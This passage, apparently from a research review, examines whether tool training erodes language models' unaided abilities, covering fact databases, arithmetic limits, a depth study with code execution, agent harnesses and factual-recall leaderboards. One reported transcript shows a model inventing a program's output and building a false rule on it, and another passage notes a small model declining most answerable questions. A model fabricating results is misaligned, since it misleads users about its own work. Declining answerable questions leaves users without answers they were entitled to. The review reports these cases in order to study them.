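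Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their model with 382 million weights comes close to Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion, which scores 34.0 on FactScore and 60.5 on T-REx. The comparison is a fair measure of what a database can add to a small model, though Llama 2 was trained on the wider web and the small models only on Wikipedia, where the test facts come from. The result also depends on how answers are scored. If only the first word of a T-REx answer counts, the 382-million-weight model with its database scores 34.6%, against 34.5% for the control and 44.4% for Llama 2.

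In the aided tests, the researchers also raised the probability of the markers that start a lookup (on FactScore) or forced a lookup at the gap (on T-REx). Both choices are reasonable for testing the database, but the scores don't measure how often the model would look something up unprompted.

### Did anything else get worse?

Taking facts out of a model might damage its use of language, so Zhao and colleagues compared each lookup model with its control on five multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning and language understanding. The lookup model with 382 million weights averaged 37.8% and its control 37.7%. The other pairs were equally close, and no lookup model averaged below its control.

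This is weaker evidence than it looks. Random guessing would score 30.7%, and the controls scored only about seven points above that, so their scores had little room to fall. The result is still encouraging, but a model large enough to do well on these tests would be a much better check.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They trained only small models, on one source of text, and offloaded only facts that fit an entity, a relation and a value. An explanation of why a war began doesn't fit, nor does a question that needs several facts combined. Each lookup also adds tokens, so training and use take more computation. When the researchers tried ordinary retrieval, giving OpenAI's GPT-2 model with 355 million weights four relevant Wikipedia passages, the model scored 75.8% on T-REx, 17 points more than their own model of that size, but lower on FactScore (20.1 against 23.9). Ordinary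 retrieval leaves the weights alone, so it causes no loss of unaided ability.

### Deleting a fact by editing the database

Retrieval can't remove a fact that the weights already hold. Someone may have a legal right to have their data deleted, but in an ordinary model no one can identify the weights that store it. Researchers usually try to make the model forget by training it further, which tends to damage related knowledge. If the fact is only in a database, deleting the entry should be enough.

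Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The task is to make a model forget 5% of the questions. The model succeeds if it can't be distinguished by a statistical test from one that never saw the deleted material, and if it can still answer everything else. They used Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion weights instead of their own small models. They trained it briefly to use lookups, and then trained it on the annotated questions with the facts in the database.

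Deleting the entries passed the test without damaging the model's other answers. The strongest competing method, which trains the model to forget the material, also reduced its general performance. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because some measures use probabilities over annotated text for one model and plain text for the other.

A bigger reservation is that the benchmark suits the method. Llama's weights held no facts about these authors to leak, because it had not encountered them before and GPT-4o had put their facts into the database. With real people, the annotating model misses some facts, which stay in the ordinary training text, and the language model learns them from there. With its database switched off, the 382-million-weight model still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, some by guessing from the wording but presumably many from memory. After someone's entry is deleted,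 a query about them might also match a similar entry about someone else, because the software accepts close matches. To honour a deletion request, a developer would need to remove the entry and then test what the model writes without it.

### Adding a database to a finished model

Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, avoided the expense of pretraining from scratch by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to query YAGO, an existing database of 109 million facts. They had another model write about 37,000 short encyclopedia-style paragraphs with the queries built in, and masked the returned values as Zhao and colleagues had. In 10% of the training queries, they replaced the value with a failure signal to teach the model to continue from its own knowledge.

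The PopQA test used only the dataset's questions about little-known subjects. Its results include no control, so the scores with the database emptied can be compared only with those of the starting checkpoints.

| Qwen3 size | Starting checkpoint | Database emptied | Database working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.4 | 17.7 | 78.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 22.3 | 21.1 | 79.0 |
| 4 billion | 23.4 | 24.7 | 80.9 |
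| 8 billion | 27.3 | 27.2 | 80.6 |

No model lost more than 1.2 points, and two gained slightly. The reliance gaps are large, at 53 to 61 points, but this test shows no sign of unaided loss. The models had already learned their facts in pretraining, and a short fine-tuning run that did not train them on the values left those facts in place. The emptied condition may have helped the models a little, because only the queries failed and the prompt normally still included the database's short description of the subject.

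However, the researchers also trained a true control on the same paragraphs without any queries, and it predicted plain text of the same kind better than the lookup models did. Averaged over the four sizes on the YAGO paragraphs, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better), was 8.75 for the lookup models and 7.03 for the controls. Some of that gap probably arose because the lookup models predicted queries that weren't there. Crespin and colleagues describe the result as giving up some performance on ordinary text in return for skill at writing queries.

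The paper's best evidence for keeping facts in a database comes from a test of changed facts. The test replaced the facts about each of 400 entities in YAGO with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population and area. The fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights gave the new answer 96.1% of the time with no further training, while training the changes into the weights took hundreds of update steps. When ordinary retrieval put the changed facts in the prompt of the same base model, it used them 87.3% of the time, and only 77.8% of the time for the best-known entities. It seems that the better a model remembers a fact, the more likely it is to ignore a correction.

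Such an edit overrides the old fact without removing it. A model that has learned Paris's real population still has it in the weights, and would presumably give it again whenever the database failed. This is a minor inconvenience when a statistic has changed, but it defeats the purpose of an edit meant to remove someone's private information. Only an approach like that of Zhao and colleagues, which limits what enters the weights in the first place, could allow facts to be deleted as well as corrected.

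### When the exchange pays

Suppose a lookup works for a share $q$ of questions, and that the model falls back to its unaided score $U$ for the rest. Its average score is $qA + (1-q)U$, where $A$ is its aided score. Setting this equal to the control's score gives the share at which the two models are equally good:

$$q = \frac{U_{\text{control}} - U}{A - U} = \frac{\text{unaided loss}}{\text{reliance gap}}$$

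The Cornell model with 382 million weights breaks even with a control that has no tool if its database works for about 6% of questions on FactScore and 69% on T-REx. The threshold is low for FactScore, which asks about obscure people, and high for T-REx, which asks for the sort of fact that a small model would have learned anyway. This comparison favors the lookup model, because a control with ordinary retrieval would start from a higher score and still have the facts in its weights.

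On present evidence, then, accuracy is a poor reason to mask facts during pretraining, and being able to correct or delete them is a much better one. But a model needs some knowledge to use a database. Crespin and colleagues point out that "population" is an obvious query for Paris, but it's hard to tell what to ask about 9-hydroxyrisperidone without knowing that it is a drug. When they removed the short descriptions from the prompt, PopQA scores fell by 13 to 23 points, even though the database still held every answer. They conclude that lookup and the knowledge in the weights are entangled, and that one can't simply replace the other.

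As a compromise, a developer could mask only the rare facts, which take a lot of model capacity to store and which small models hardly learn, and let the model learn common ones in the usual way. This would probably remove much of the loss on T-REx. But it would limit deletion to the masked facts, so the developer would have to decide before pretraining which facts someone might later ask to remove.

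## What current models can do without tools

The lookup models in the previous section were small, and researchers had deliberately left facts out of them. Companies that sell language models rarely publish a control trained without tools, so for the models people use, we can only track whether unaided scores are rising or falling. The trend depends on the task. Recent models solve competition mathematics without tools far better than models of a similar size did two years ago. Even the strongest models still fail at long exact computations unless they can run code. Factual recall has improved in some companies' models and declined in others'.

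### Why long calculations are hard

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network built as a stack of layers. To predict a token, the network passes information from the earlier tokens through the layers in order, and each layer processes it further. The number of layers is fixed, so the model can do only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each token.

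Arithmetic can require a long sequence of steps. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000. Adding one to the second number changes every digit of the answer, so a model that answers immediately must work out the carry across the whole number before it writes the first digit.

Written steps get around this limit because every new token gives the model another pass through its layers, but the number of steps grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Multiplying two 3-digit numbers by the school method takes 9 single-digit products, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400, plus the additions. If a model gets each product right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all $n$ right with probability $p^n$. For 400 products, that is 67% if $p$ is 99.9% and only 2% if $p$ is 99%. Real models sometimes catch their own mistakes, so these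 figures are only illustrative, but they show why a model that seems reliable on short multiplications can fail on long ones.

### A bound on memorising sums

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) offer a different explanation in *T1*, that small models don't have room for all the arithmetic they need. They studied how a small model can check its own work. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a checker picks the best. In their theoretical example, the checker has to decide whether an equation $a + b = c$ is true, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to $M-1$ and $c$ can be anything up to $2M-2$. There are about $2M^3$ such equations, or 2 billion when $M$ is 1,000.

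Their bound concerns mutual information, which here measures how much the weights reveal about the equations in the training data. Let $X$ be those equations, $\theta$ the weights, and $P$ the problem that the equations come from. For a learner whose error rate is close to the best possible, they state that

$$I(X;\theta \mid P) = \Omega(M^3) \ \text{ without a tool}, \qquad I(X;\theta \mid P) = 0 \ \text{ with a tool.}$$

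$\Omega(M^3)$ means growth at least in proportion to $M^3$, so going from three-digit to four-digit numbers would multiply the amount to memorise by about a thousand. With a tool that checks sums, the weights don't need to store anything about particular equations.

The trouble with this argument is that a network's weights can hold a procedure as well as a table. Children learn to add three-digit numbers in columns and carry, rather than memorising the sum of every pair. Suppose that some setting of the weights does this correctly for all numbers below $M$. That setting is the same whichever equations appear in the training data, so it contains no information about them. Kang and colleagues use this reasoning for the tool, but it gives zero without a tool too. Their bound fits a learner that treats each sum as a separate fact, but not one that finds the rule.

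The theorem by Houliston and colleagues about storing facts doesn't have this weakness, because no rule connects one person's birthday to another's. A developer who moves a million birthdays into a database therefore frees a lot of room in the weights, but moving addition to a calculator probably frees very little, since the procedure is short.

Kang and colleagues also asked two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, to check calculations on increasingly long lists of three-digit numbers. The smaller model got much worse as the lists grew, while the larger one stayed stable. When the smaller model could write and run code, most of its drop in accuracy disappeared. The researchers take this as a sign that the smaller model can't memorise enough arithmetic, but memorisation doesn't explain the larger model's success. There are 656 billion ways to pick four three-digit numbers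 in order, far more than 3 billion weights could store answers for. A model that stays accurate as the list grows has to be calculating. The smaller model probably calculates too, but less reliably, and each added number gives it another chance to make a mistake.

### Writing a program without running it

A code interpreter might raise scores for two reasons: the model expresses its method as a program, and a computer carries the program out. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated them. They used 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting, geometry and finding routes through networks. Six models attempted each problem three times under each of these conditions:

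1. The model reasoned in words and gave an answer. It scored 17.2%.
2. The model wrote a Python program, then worked through it in writing to predict what it would output. It scored 17.4%.
3. The researchers ran the program from the second condition on a computer and took its output as the answer. It scored 48.8%.

Writing the method as code made no detectable difference by itself, but running the code added about 31 points. In 33.1% of the attempts, the program gave the right answer when a computer ran it, but the model got the wrong answer when it traced the same program itself. The opposite happened in 1.6%. The models could often describe a correct method that they couldn't carry out. More than half of the attempts failed even when a computer ran the code, so the models also wrote many wrong programs.

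The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are smaller or older than the best models of 2026. As Tong and colleagues gradually made the problems harder, for example by using longer numbers, the advantage of running the code grew. A stronger model might therefore do well on problems of the size tested and still fail on larger ones.

### The depth study

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested whether that happens to leading models. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) They wanted a task that they could lengthen without changing its nature, and that a model couldn't solve by a shortcut or by remembering a similar problem.

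The task is to reconstruct a hidden function one term at a time. The function takes some switches and 12 data bits as input, each on or off. Each term pairs one switch with three data bits, and equals 1 if all four are on and 0 otherwise. The function outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise.

At depth $g$, the model receives the first $g$ terms and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and has to name the three data bits in the next term. In every example, the next term's switch is on and all the later switches are off. If $a_j$ is the switch for term $j$, $v$ the data bits, and $M_j(v)$ equals 1 when the three bits for that term are all on, the output is

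$$y = \Big(\bigoplus_{j=1}^{g} a_j M_j(v)\Big) \oplus M_{g+1}(v)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding and keeping only whether the result is odd or even. The model knows everything in the large brackets, so it can work out that part and find the value of the unknown term in each example.

Suppose $g$ is 2. The first known term uses bits 2, 5 and 7, and the second uses bits 1, 5 and 9. In one example, both switches are on, every data bit is on except 3 and 9, and the output is 1. The first term equals 1, and the second equals 0 because bit 9 is off. The known terms already account for the output, so the unknown term must equal 0, which means it uses bit 3 or bit 9. If the output had been 0, the unknown term would have to equal 1, and it could use neither bit. With enough examples, only one set of three bits fits them all.

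The depth $g$ is therefore the number of known terms the model must account for, and it measures how much exact bookkeeping one step requires. The switches for the known terms are on about half the time, so across the 32 examples the model must evaluate about 240 active terms at $g = 15$ and about 4,100 at $g = 255$. The method is the same at every depth, and a short program can carry it out. The researchers always supply the correct earlier terms, so a mistake at one depth doesn't affect the next.

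Mistakes within a step are more damaging, because one misjudged term reverses the result for the whole example. If a model misjudges each active term independently with probability $e$, it gets an example with $m$ active terms right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + (1-2e)^m)$. With a 1% error rate, its accuracy is about 93% for 8 active terms and 54% for 128, which is barely better than chance.

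Koplow and colleagues gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both set to reason at length, with and without the companies' own code-execution tools. Random guessing succeeds once in 220 attempts.

| Depth $g$ | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, code | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
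| 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |

Four of Sol's requests with code at the greatest depth ended in server errors. Counting them as failures gives an accuracy of 88%, which still leaves a gap of 87 points. There were only ten attempts per condition at $g = 15$ and none between 15 and 127, so the study shows that accuracy collapses but not where it starts to.

Small models lost accuracy much sooner. Without tools, Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion weights were close to guessing by $g = 31$. With up to ten rounds of writing and running code, the versions of these models that reason before answering kept high accuracy at much greater depths. To test whether having a working program was enough, the researchers let the models solve a step at $g = 31$ with code, left the program and its output in the context, and told the models that they could no longer run anything.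 On the next step, the smaller model got 0.2% right and the larger one 0.4%, and three chances to revise their answers didn't help. As in the study by Tong and colleagues, a correct program was of little use to a model that had to carry it out itself.

An earlier version of the study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* (Galanti, 2026) describes the same pattern in those models, which lasted longer than small models but still got worse with depth. Galanti adds that the task is deliberately narrow and doesn't show how often this collapse happens in ordinary work, where the information a model has to track is less like algebra.

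The 98-point gap for Opus 4.8 at $g = 255$ is a reliance gap, not evidence of lost unaided ability. Earlier models also got worse with depth, and there is no sign that any language model could ever do this task alone at that depth, so for work of this kind code gives models an ability they never had.

### Agents that do better without tools

On other tasks, taking the tools away can help. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three openly released models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, on their own and inside three agent harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that runs its tool calls, supplies instructions and keeps track of the work. The harnesses, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, gave the models tools such as a command line, file search and web access.

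Kimi, running in the OpenCode harness, attempted each of the 30 problems on the 2026 AIME four times and got 104 of the 120 attempts right. When the researchers removed the tool descriptions and accompanying instructions but left the rest of the harness in place, it got 116 right. It solved 29 problems on all four attempts but never solved the remaining one, although it had solved all 30 at least once with tools.

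Tools therefore made Kimi less consistent, but helped it solve one problem that it didn't solve without them. Someone who asks only once would prefer the version without tools, which is right 97% of the time, while someone who can try several times and check the answers would prefer the version with tools, which eventually solves every problem. But one problem is very little evidence, since a model that sometimes solves a problem can still fail four times in a row by chance.

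Removing the tools didn't always help. Zhou and colleagues ran the same experiment with Qwen and Kimi on the AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average accuracy rose in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark in OpenCode, but fell in three of the four in ZeroClaw. The experiment changed both the prompt and the available tools, so a gain could come from a shorter prompt rather than the missing tools.

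The harnesses also had mixed effects compared with the bare models. Every harness lowered Qwen's score on all five tests that ask for a final answer. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen scored 80.3% without a harness or tools, and between 66.2% and 77.8% with them. ZeroClaw raised Gemma's score on all five tests, but OpenCode lowered it on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard test written by specialists) that have checkable answers. Gemma got 164 of these 587 questions right alone and 140 in OpenCode.

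The totals also combine gains and losses. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen with OpenClaw answered 8 questions that it missed alone, but missed 36 that it had answered alone. With ZeroClaw, it gained 13 and lost 18. Since the weights didn't change, the model still had the ability to answer the questions it lost, but didn't use it in that setting. The same thing happened to the Qwen3 models that did worse when they were merely offered a Python interpreter. A low score inside an agent is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do unaided.

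### Competition mathematics

Qwen's results on the AIME also show how much models' unaided mathematics has improved. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% on the 2024 competition before Feng and colleagues trained it to use an interpreter. Qwen3.5-27B, a slightly smaller model, averaged 89.2% without tools on the 2026 competition. The models differ in training and in how much they write before answering, and the exams differ too, but a difference in difficulty would not easily explain a rise of more than 60 points.

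AIME results don't conflict with the depth study. The AIME forbids calculators, so a good student can solve its problems by hand with a clever idea and a moderate amount of calculation. In the depth study, the idea is simple and the calculation is enormous. A model can get much better at finding the right approach and still fail to carry out thousands of exact steps. Competition scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model could replace a broken code interpreter.

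Scores on these math tests are also approaching their maximum. A model that already solves 97% of the problems has little to gain from a tool, and further improvement will be hard to see. To detect a loss in mathematical ability, a test needs problems that the model sometimes gets wrong.

### Recall of facts across model generations

Factual recall offers a better series of results, because one group has tested many models on the same questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, measures recall with 2,104 questions that reflect what people search for, such as the boiling point of triphosgene or who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the facts were probably in the models' training data. The researchers kept only questions that five openly released models all got wrong without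 search, so the test is hard and scores are low.

They also tested search with another 1,884 questions, giving every model the same search engine. The table lists models in order of release within each group. "Declined" is the share of recall questions that a model didn't attempt, and "correct if attempted" is its accuracy on the rest. All figures are percentages, and most recall and search scores have a margin of error of about 2 points.

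| Model | Recall, no tools | Declined | Correct if attempted | Search test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 64.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 77.6 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 64.6 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 11.3 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2 | 29.9 | 47.4 | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 14.0 | 35.5 | 73.2 |
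| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.4 | 45.1 | 37.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 42.2 | 74.5 |
| o4-mini (small) | 20.5 | 10.5 | 22.9 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5 mini (small) | 16.0 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 67.9 |

(For Sonnet 4.5, the paper also gives a search score of 69.8, which is still an improvement on Sonnet 4.)

Among the large models, Google's have clearly improved. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall and 20 points higher on search. In March 2026 Mikhail Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter about AI benchmarks, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both public leaderboards, with 78.9% on recall and 85.6% on search. Its gain in recall over Gemini 3 Pro is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of decline.

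Among OpenAI's large models, GPT-5 scored about the same as o3 but was more accurate on the questions it attempted, because it declined more of those it would have got wrong. GPT-5.1 then scored almost 13 points lower than GPT-5. Scores for Anthropic's Opus models fell from 33.2% to 30.6%, which is within the margin of error. However, Opus 4.5 got fewer questions right than Opus 4.1 despite attempting many more, so the decline in recall may be larger than the scores indicate. Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, improved by almost 9 points.

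For small models, the only direct comparison is between o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, and the score fell from 20.5% to 16.0%. But GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the questions and got about half of the rest right. It may have as much knowledge as o4-mini and decline more often when it is unsure. This is arguably better for users, because a refusal is more likely than a wrong answer to prompt them to search.

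The differences between large and small models from the same company are much bigger than the changes over time.

| Larger and smaller model | Recall, no tools | Search test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 63.2 and 30.7 | 63.9 and 60.0 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 55.8 and 16.0 | 77.7 and 67.9 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 58.6 and 15.8 | 75.3 and 67.3 |

The smaller model trails by 33 to 43 points on recall but only 4 to 10 on search. A small model has less room for facts, but it can use a search engine almost as well. If a company switches customers to a cheaper model with search, the quality of answers will hardly drop while the search works, but if the search fails, customers will have a much weaker model than before.

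The search and recall tests use different questions, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't give a reliance gap. A closer estimate is possible with *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected set of 1,000 short factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test. *SimpleQA Verified* reports that models with tools get nearly all of them right, so the reliance gap on this test is roughly the share of questions a model can't answer from recall, and it shrinks as recall improves. The paper also found that correcting the questions significantly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and two Claude models and raised that of o4-mini. A series that combined older SimpleQA scores with newer scores from the corrected version could therefore show a rise or fall that never happened.

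### What the trends can't show

These results don't show whether tool training has made any commercial model worse at recall, because successive models also differ in other ways. Gemini 3 Pro gained 13 points, but it might have gained 18 without tool training. The slight fall from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 might have happened even without tool training if, for instance, Anthropic made the new model smaller. Outsiders can't rule this out because companies don't usually disclose the size of their models.

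If tool training were replacing memory, we might expect recall to fall while search improves. Opus 4.5 fits this pattern, with slightly worse recall than Opus 4.1 and a search score 8 points higher. GPT-5.1 doesn't, since it scored 13 points lower than GPT-5 on recall and 15 points lower on search. Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 don't fit it either, because they improved at both.

One possible reason for such changes is how much a model reasons before it answers. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) argues that reasoning helps models reach knowledge already stored in their weights. The researchers used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and asked them factual questions without search in both modes. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference in score comes from how the model uses them. A company that lowers the default amount of reasoning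 to save money could therefore reduce recall without removing any facts from the weights.

Recall may lag behind mathematics even if tool training does no harm. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work using reinforcement learning for question answering had always let the model consult outside documents. Reinforcement learning for mathematics, by contrast, has often had models work out answers in writing. If companies have followed the published research, their models have had a lot of practice at reasoning and searching but little at recall. That would make recall improve slowly, not decline.

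The leaderboard's main results also date from December 2025, before Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol existed. Repeating the test on newer models would extend the series, but there would still be no control model. Training a control would be expensive at the scale of a leading model but feasible at a small scale, and researchers have already done something similar by fine-tuning openly released models.

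## Whether tool training erodes unaided reasoning

Researchers have trained several openly released models to use tools and then tested them without tools. The changes in score ranged from a drop of 29 points out of 100 to a modest gain. The main difference seems to be whether training included problems that the model had to solve without tools. Models that kept practising such problems mostly held their scores, while models trained only on tool-using examples got much worse.

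### Fine-tuning on tool-using solutions

Cheng and colleagues wanted to teach Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion weights that already reasons at length in writing, to use a Python interpreter without losing its ability to reason without one. They had a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solve mathematics problems with an interpreter and collected its solutions as examples. They kept the problems on which that model did much better with the interpreter than without it, so that the examples would show cases where the interpreter helped.

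They then fine-tuned two versions of the smaller model, one only on tool-using solutions and the other on a mixture of tool-using solutions and solutions written entirely in words. The table gives percentages on BeyondAIME, the set of hard competition-style problems on which the same group had found that offering a tool lowers scores.

| Training | Unaided score | Unaided answers cut off | Aided score |
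|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 54.3 | 0 | 50.3 |
| Tool-using solutions only | 34.1 | 44 | 53.5 |
| Mixed solutions | 49.0 | 19 | 53.0 |

Training on tool-using solutions alone cost the model 20.2 points without tools. With the interpreter, it scored 53.5%, slightly less than the starting checkpoint had scored with no tool at all. Using the starting checkpoint in place of a control, the reliance gap splits like this:

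$$53.5 - 34.1 = (53.5 - 54.3) + (54.3 - 34.1) = -0.8 + 20.2 = 19.4$$

On this test, the whole reliance gap came from a loss of unaided ability. With the interpreter, the model only matched the starting checkpoint's unaided score. On HMMT, another competition, the model did improve, scoring 75.0% with the interpreter against 68.8% for the starting checkpoint without one.

Most of the damage seems to come from unfinished answers. If every answer that hit the length limit counts as wrong, the tool-only version got 61% of its finished answers right (34.1 out of 56), and the mixed version got 60%. Both figures are higher than the starting checkpoint's 54.3%, although the finished problems are probably easier. To match the checkpoint's score, the tool-only version would have had to solve 46% of the problems on which it ran out of space, which seems achievable since it solved more than half of all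 the problems before training.

In one transcript that Cheng and colleagues published, a model had to find which whole numbers can't be formed by adding and subtracting a fixed number of powers of two. With no interpreter available, it wrote a Python program to check whether four powers are enough to make 31, then wrote "False" as if the program had printed it. A working version would have printed "True", because 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31. The model treated its invented result as evidence for a general rule, invented more results to support the rule, and then repeated nearly identical lines more than 1,500 times until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens.

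This looks more like a habit than a lost ability, since the model still reasoned about the problem but wrote its reasoning as code that had to be run. Testing it with a prompt that rules out code, or after brief retraining on written solutions, would show how much of the 20 points is due to habit.

Mixing in written solutions recovered 14.9 of the 20.2 points and barely lowered the score when the interpreter was available. The method resembles the replay that Marek and colleagues used to prevent forgetting in small models. Some of the remaining 5-point gap may be chance, since each score rests on a few hundred attempts. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions might also weaken a model that already reasons well, whether or not those solutions use tools. A version fine-tuned only on written solutions would separate the effect of the tool from the effect of fine-tuning.

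### Unaided scores after reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 4,325 difficult problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They chose problems that a strong reasoning model from DeepSeek got wrong at least three times in eight attempts, so that the difficulty would encourage the use of the interpreter. Each problem appeared in two forms, one with the interpreter and one in which the model had to reason in text alone.

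A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went through the same stages. The table compares the starting checkpoints with the finished models, in percentages averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

| Test | 4B: start, unaided | 4B: finished, unaided | 4B: finished, aided | 30B: start, unaided | 30B: finished, unaided | 30B: finished, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
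| HMMT 2025 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 57.0 | 61.0 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |

Without tools, the finished models scored higher than their starting checkpoints in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the smaller model's AIME score, which fell by 3.3 points. The AIME has only 30 problems, and the drop amounts to 8 of 240 attempts, so it could easily be chance. On BeyondAIME, the smaller model's score rose from 54.3% to 58.5%, so the early damage from fine-tuning did not last. The model still had a reliance gap of 12.8 points, but it came entirely from the points the interpreter added.

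These results show that a model can learn to use a tool without getting worse at unaided reasoning. But no control model received the same amount of reinforcement learning on written solutions alone, so tool training may have improved unaided reasoning less than text-only training would have. Text-only training can raise scores considerably, as it did for Feng and colleagues' model. A text-only version of the smaller Qwen3 model might have scored above 58.5% on BeyondAIME.

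The success of the reinforcement learning also depended on how much fine-tuning came before it. With a 30-billion-weight model, training worked after eight passes through the fine-tuning examples but collapsed after one or 16. After one pass, the model already called the interpreter often but not usefully, and by 16 it seemed to be copying quirks of the larger model's answers. A developer who expects reinforcement learning to repair the damage from fine-tuning therefore has to choose carefully when to switch from one to the other.

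### Scores that fall when a tool is on offer

A model can also do worse simply because the prompt offers it a tool. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model lost 8 points on BeyondAIME this way, while making almost no tool calls. The smaller model dropped further on HMMT, from 68.8% to 58.3%.

Cheng and colleagues attribute these drops to the long reasoning of thinking models, which they describe as easily disrupted, unlike that of standard instruct models. But in their own results, the instruct version of the 30-billion-weight model, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, fell even further, from 51.3% to 39.5%. It called the interpreter 1.38 times per answer on average, so bad tool use may explain some of its fall, but thinking models are clearly not the only ones affected.

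A test for erosion that leaves the tool description in the prompt but blocks the calls mixes the model's unaided ability with the effect of blocking the tool. If blocking the tool makes the unaided score artificially low, any recovery from that score will look like a benefit of having the tool. For this reason, *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, removes both the tool and its description.

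### A smaller study with larger losses

Software usually describes every available tool in the prompt. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, wanted small models to learn the tools well enough to work without these descriptions. In the industrial maintenance tasks they studied, descriptions of 23 tools took up about 2,200 of the prompt's 2,400 tokens.

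They used QLoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights, stores them at low precision and trains a small set of additional weights. The 1,741 training examples covered facts about the tools and step-by-step plans for using them, but included no ordinary questions. The models learned the tools well. After training, Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.635 on a scale from 0 to 1 for matching the correct tools without any tool descriptions, while the untrained model scored 0.47 with all the descriptions provided.

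The researchers then asked the models 100 multiple-choice questions on school science, common sense and general knowledge. Gemma's score fell from 84 to 67, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 75 to 46.

A sample of 100 questions is small but large enough to show that the losses are real. After training, Gemma missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 4 it had previously missed. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. The size of the loss is much less certain, since Gemma's results are consistent with a drop of anywhere from about 8 to 26 points.

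The sample is too small for finer comparisons. Shemla and colleagues suggest that a smaller adapter preserves more of a model's general ability, because Gemma scored 69 with a small adapter and 67 with a larger one, a difference of two questions. They also describe Qwen3's loss as especially severe in logic, where its score fell from 75% to 25%. The 40 general-knowledge questions covered five subjects, so the model probably went from six right answers out of eight to two. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

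It isn't clear what the models lost, either. They had to reason step by step within 512 tokens and then give an answer. A model that had learned to turn every request into a maintenance plan might answer badly because of that habit, much as the tool-only version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept writing programs. The loss looks like ordinary forgetting after narrow fine-tuning, and training on the same number of examples about any other narrow subject might have done similar damage. The multiple-choice questions have nothing to do with industrial tools, so the models did not lose a skill by handing it over to tools and no longer practicing it.

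### Separate credit for each step

Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft AI reached the opposite result with a method called Competence-Aware Reinforcement Learning (CARL). They wanted a model to learn when it needs a tool. This is hard when the whole attempt gets a single reward, because that reward encourages pointless calls along with useful ones.

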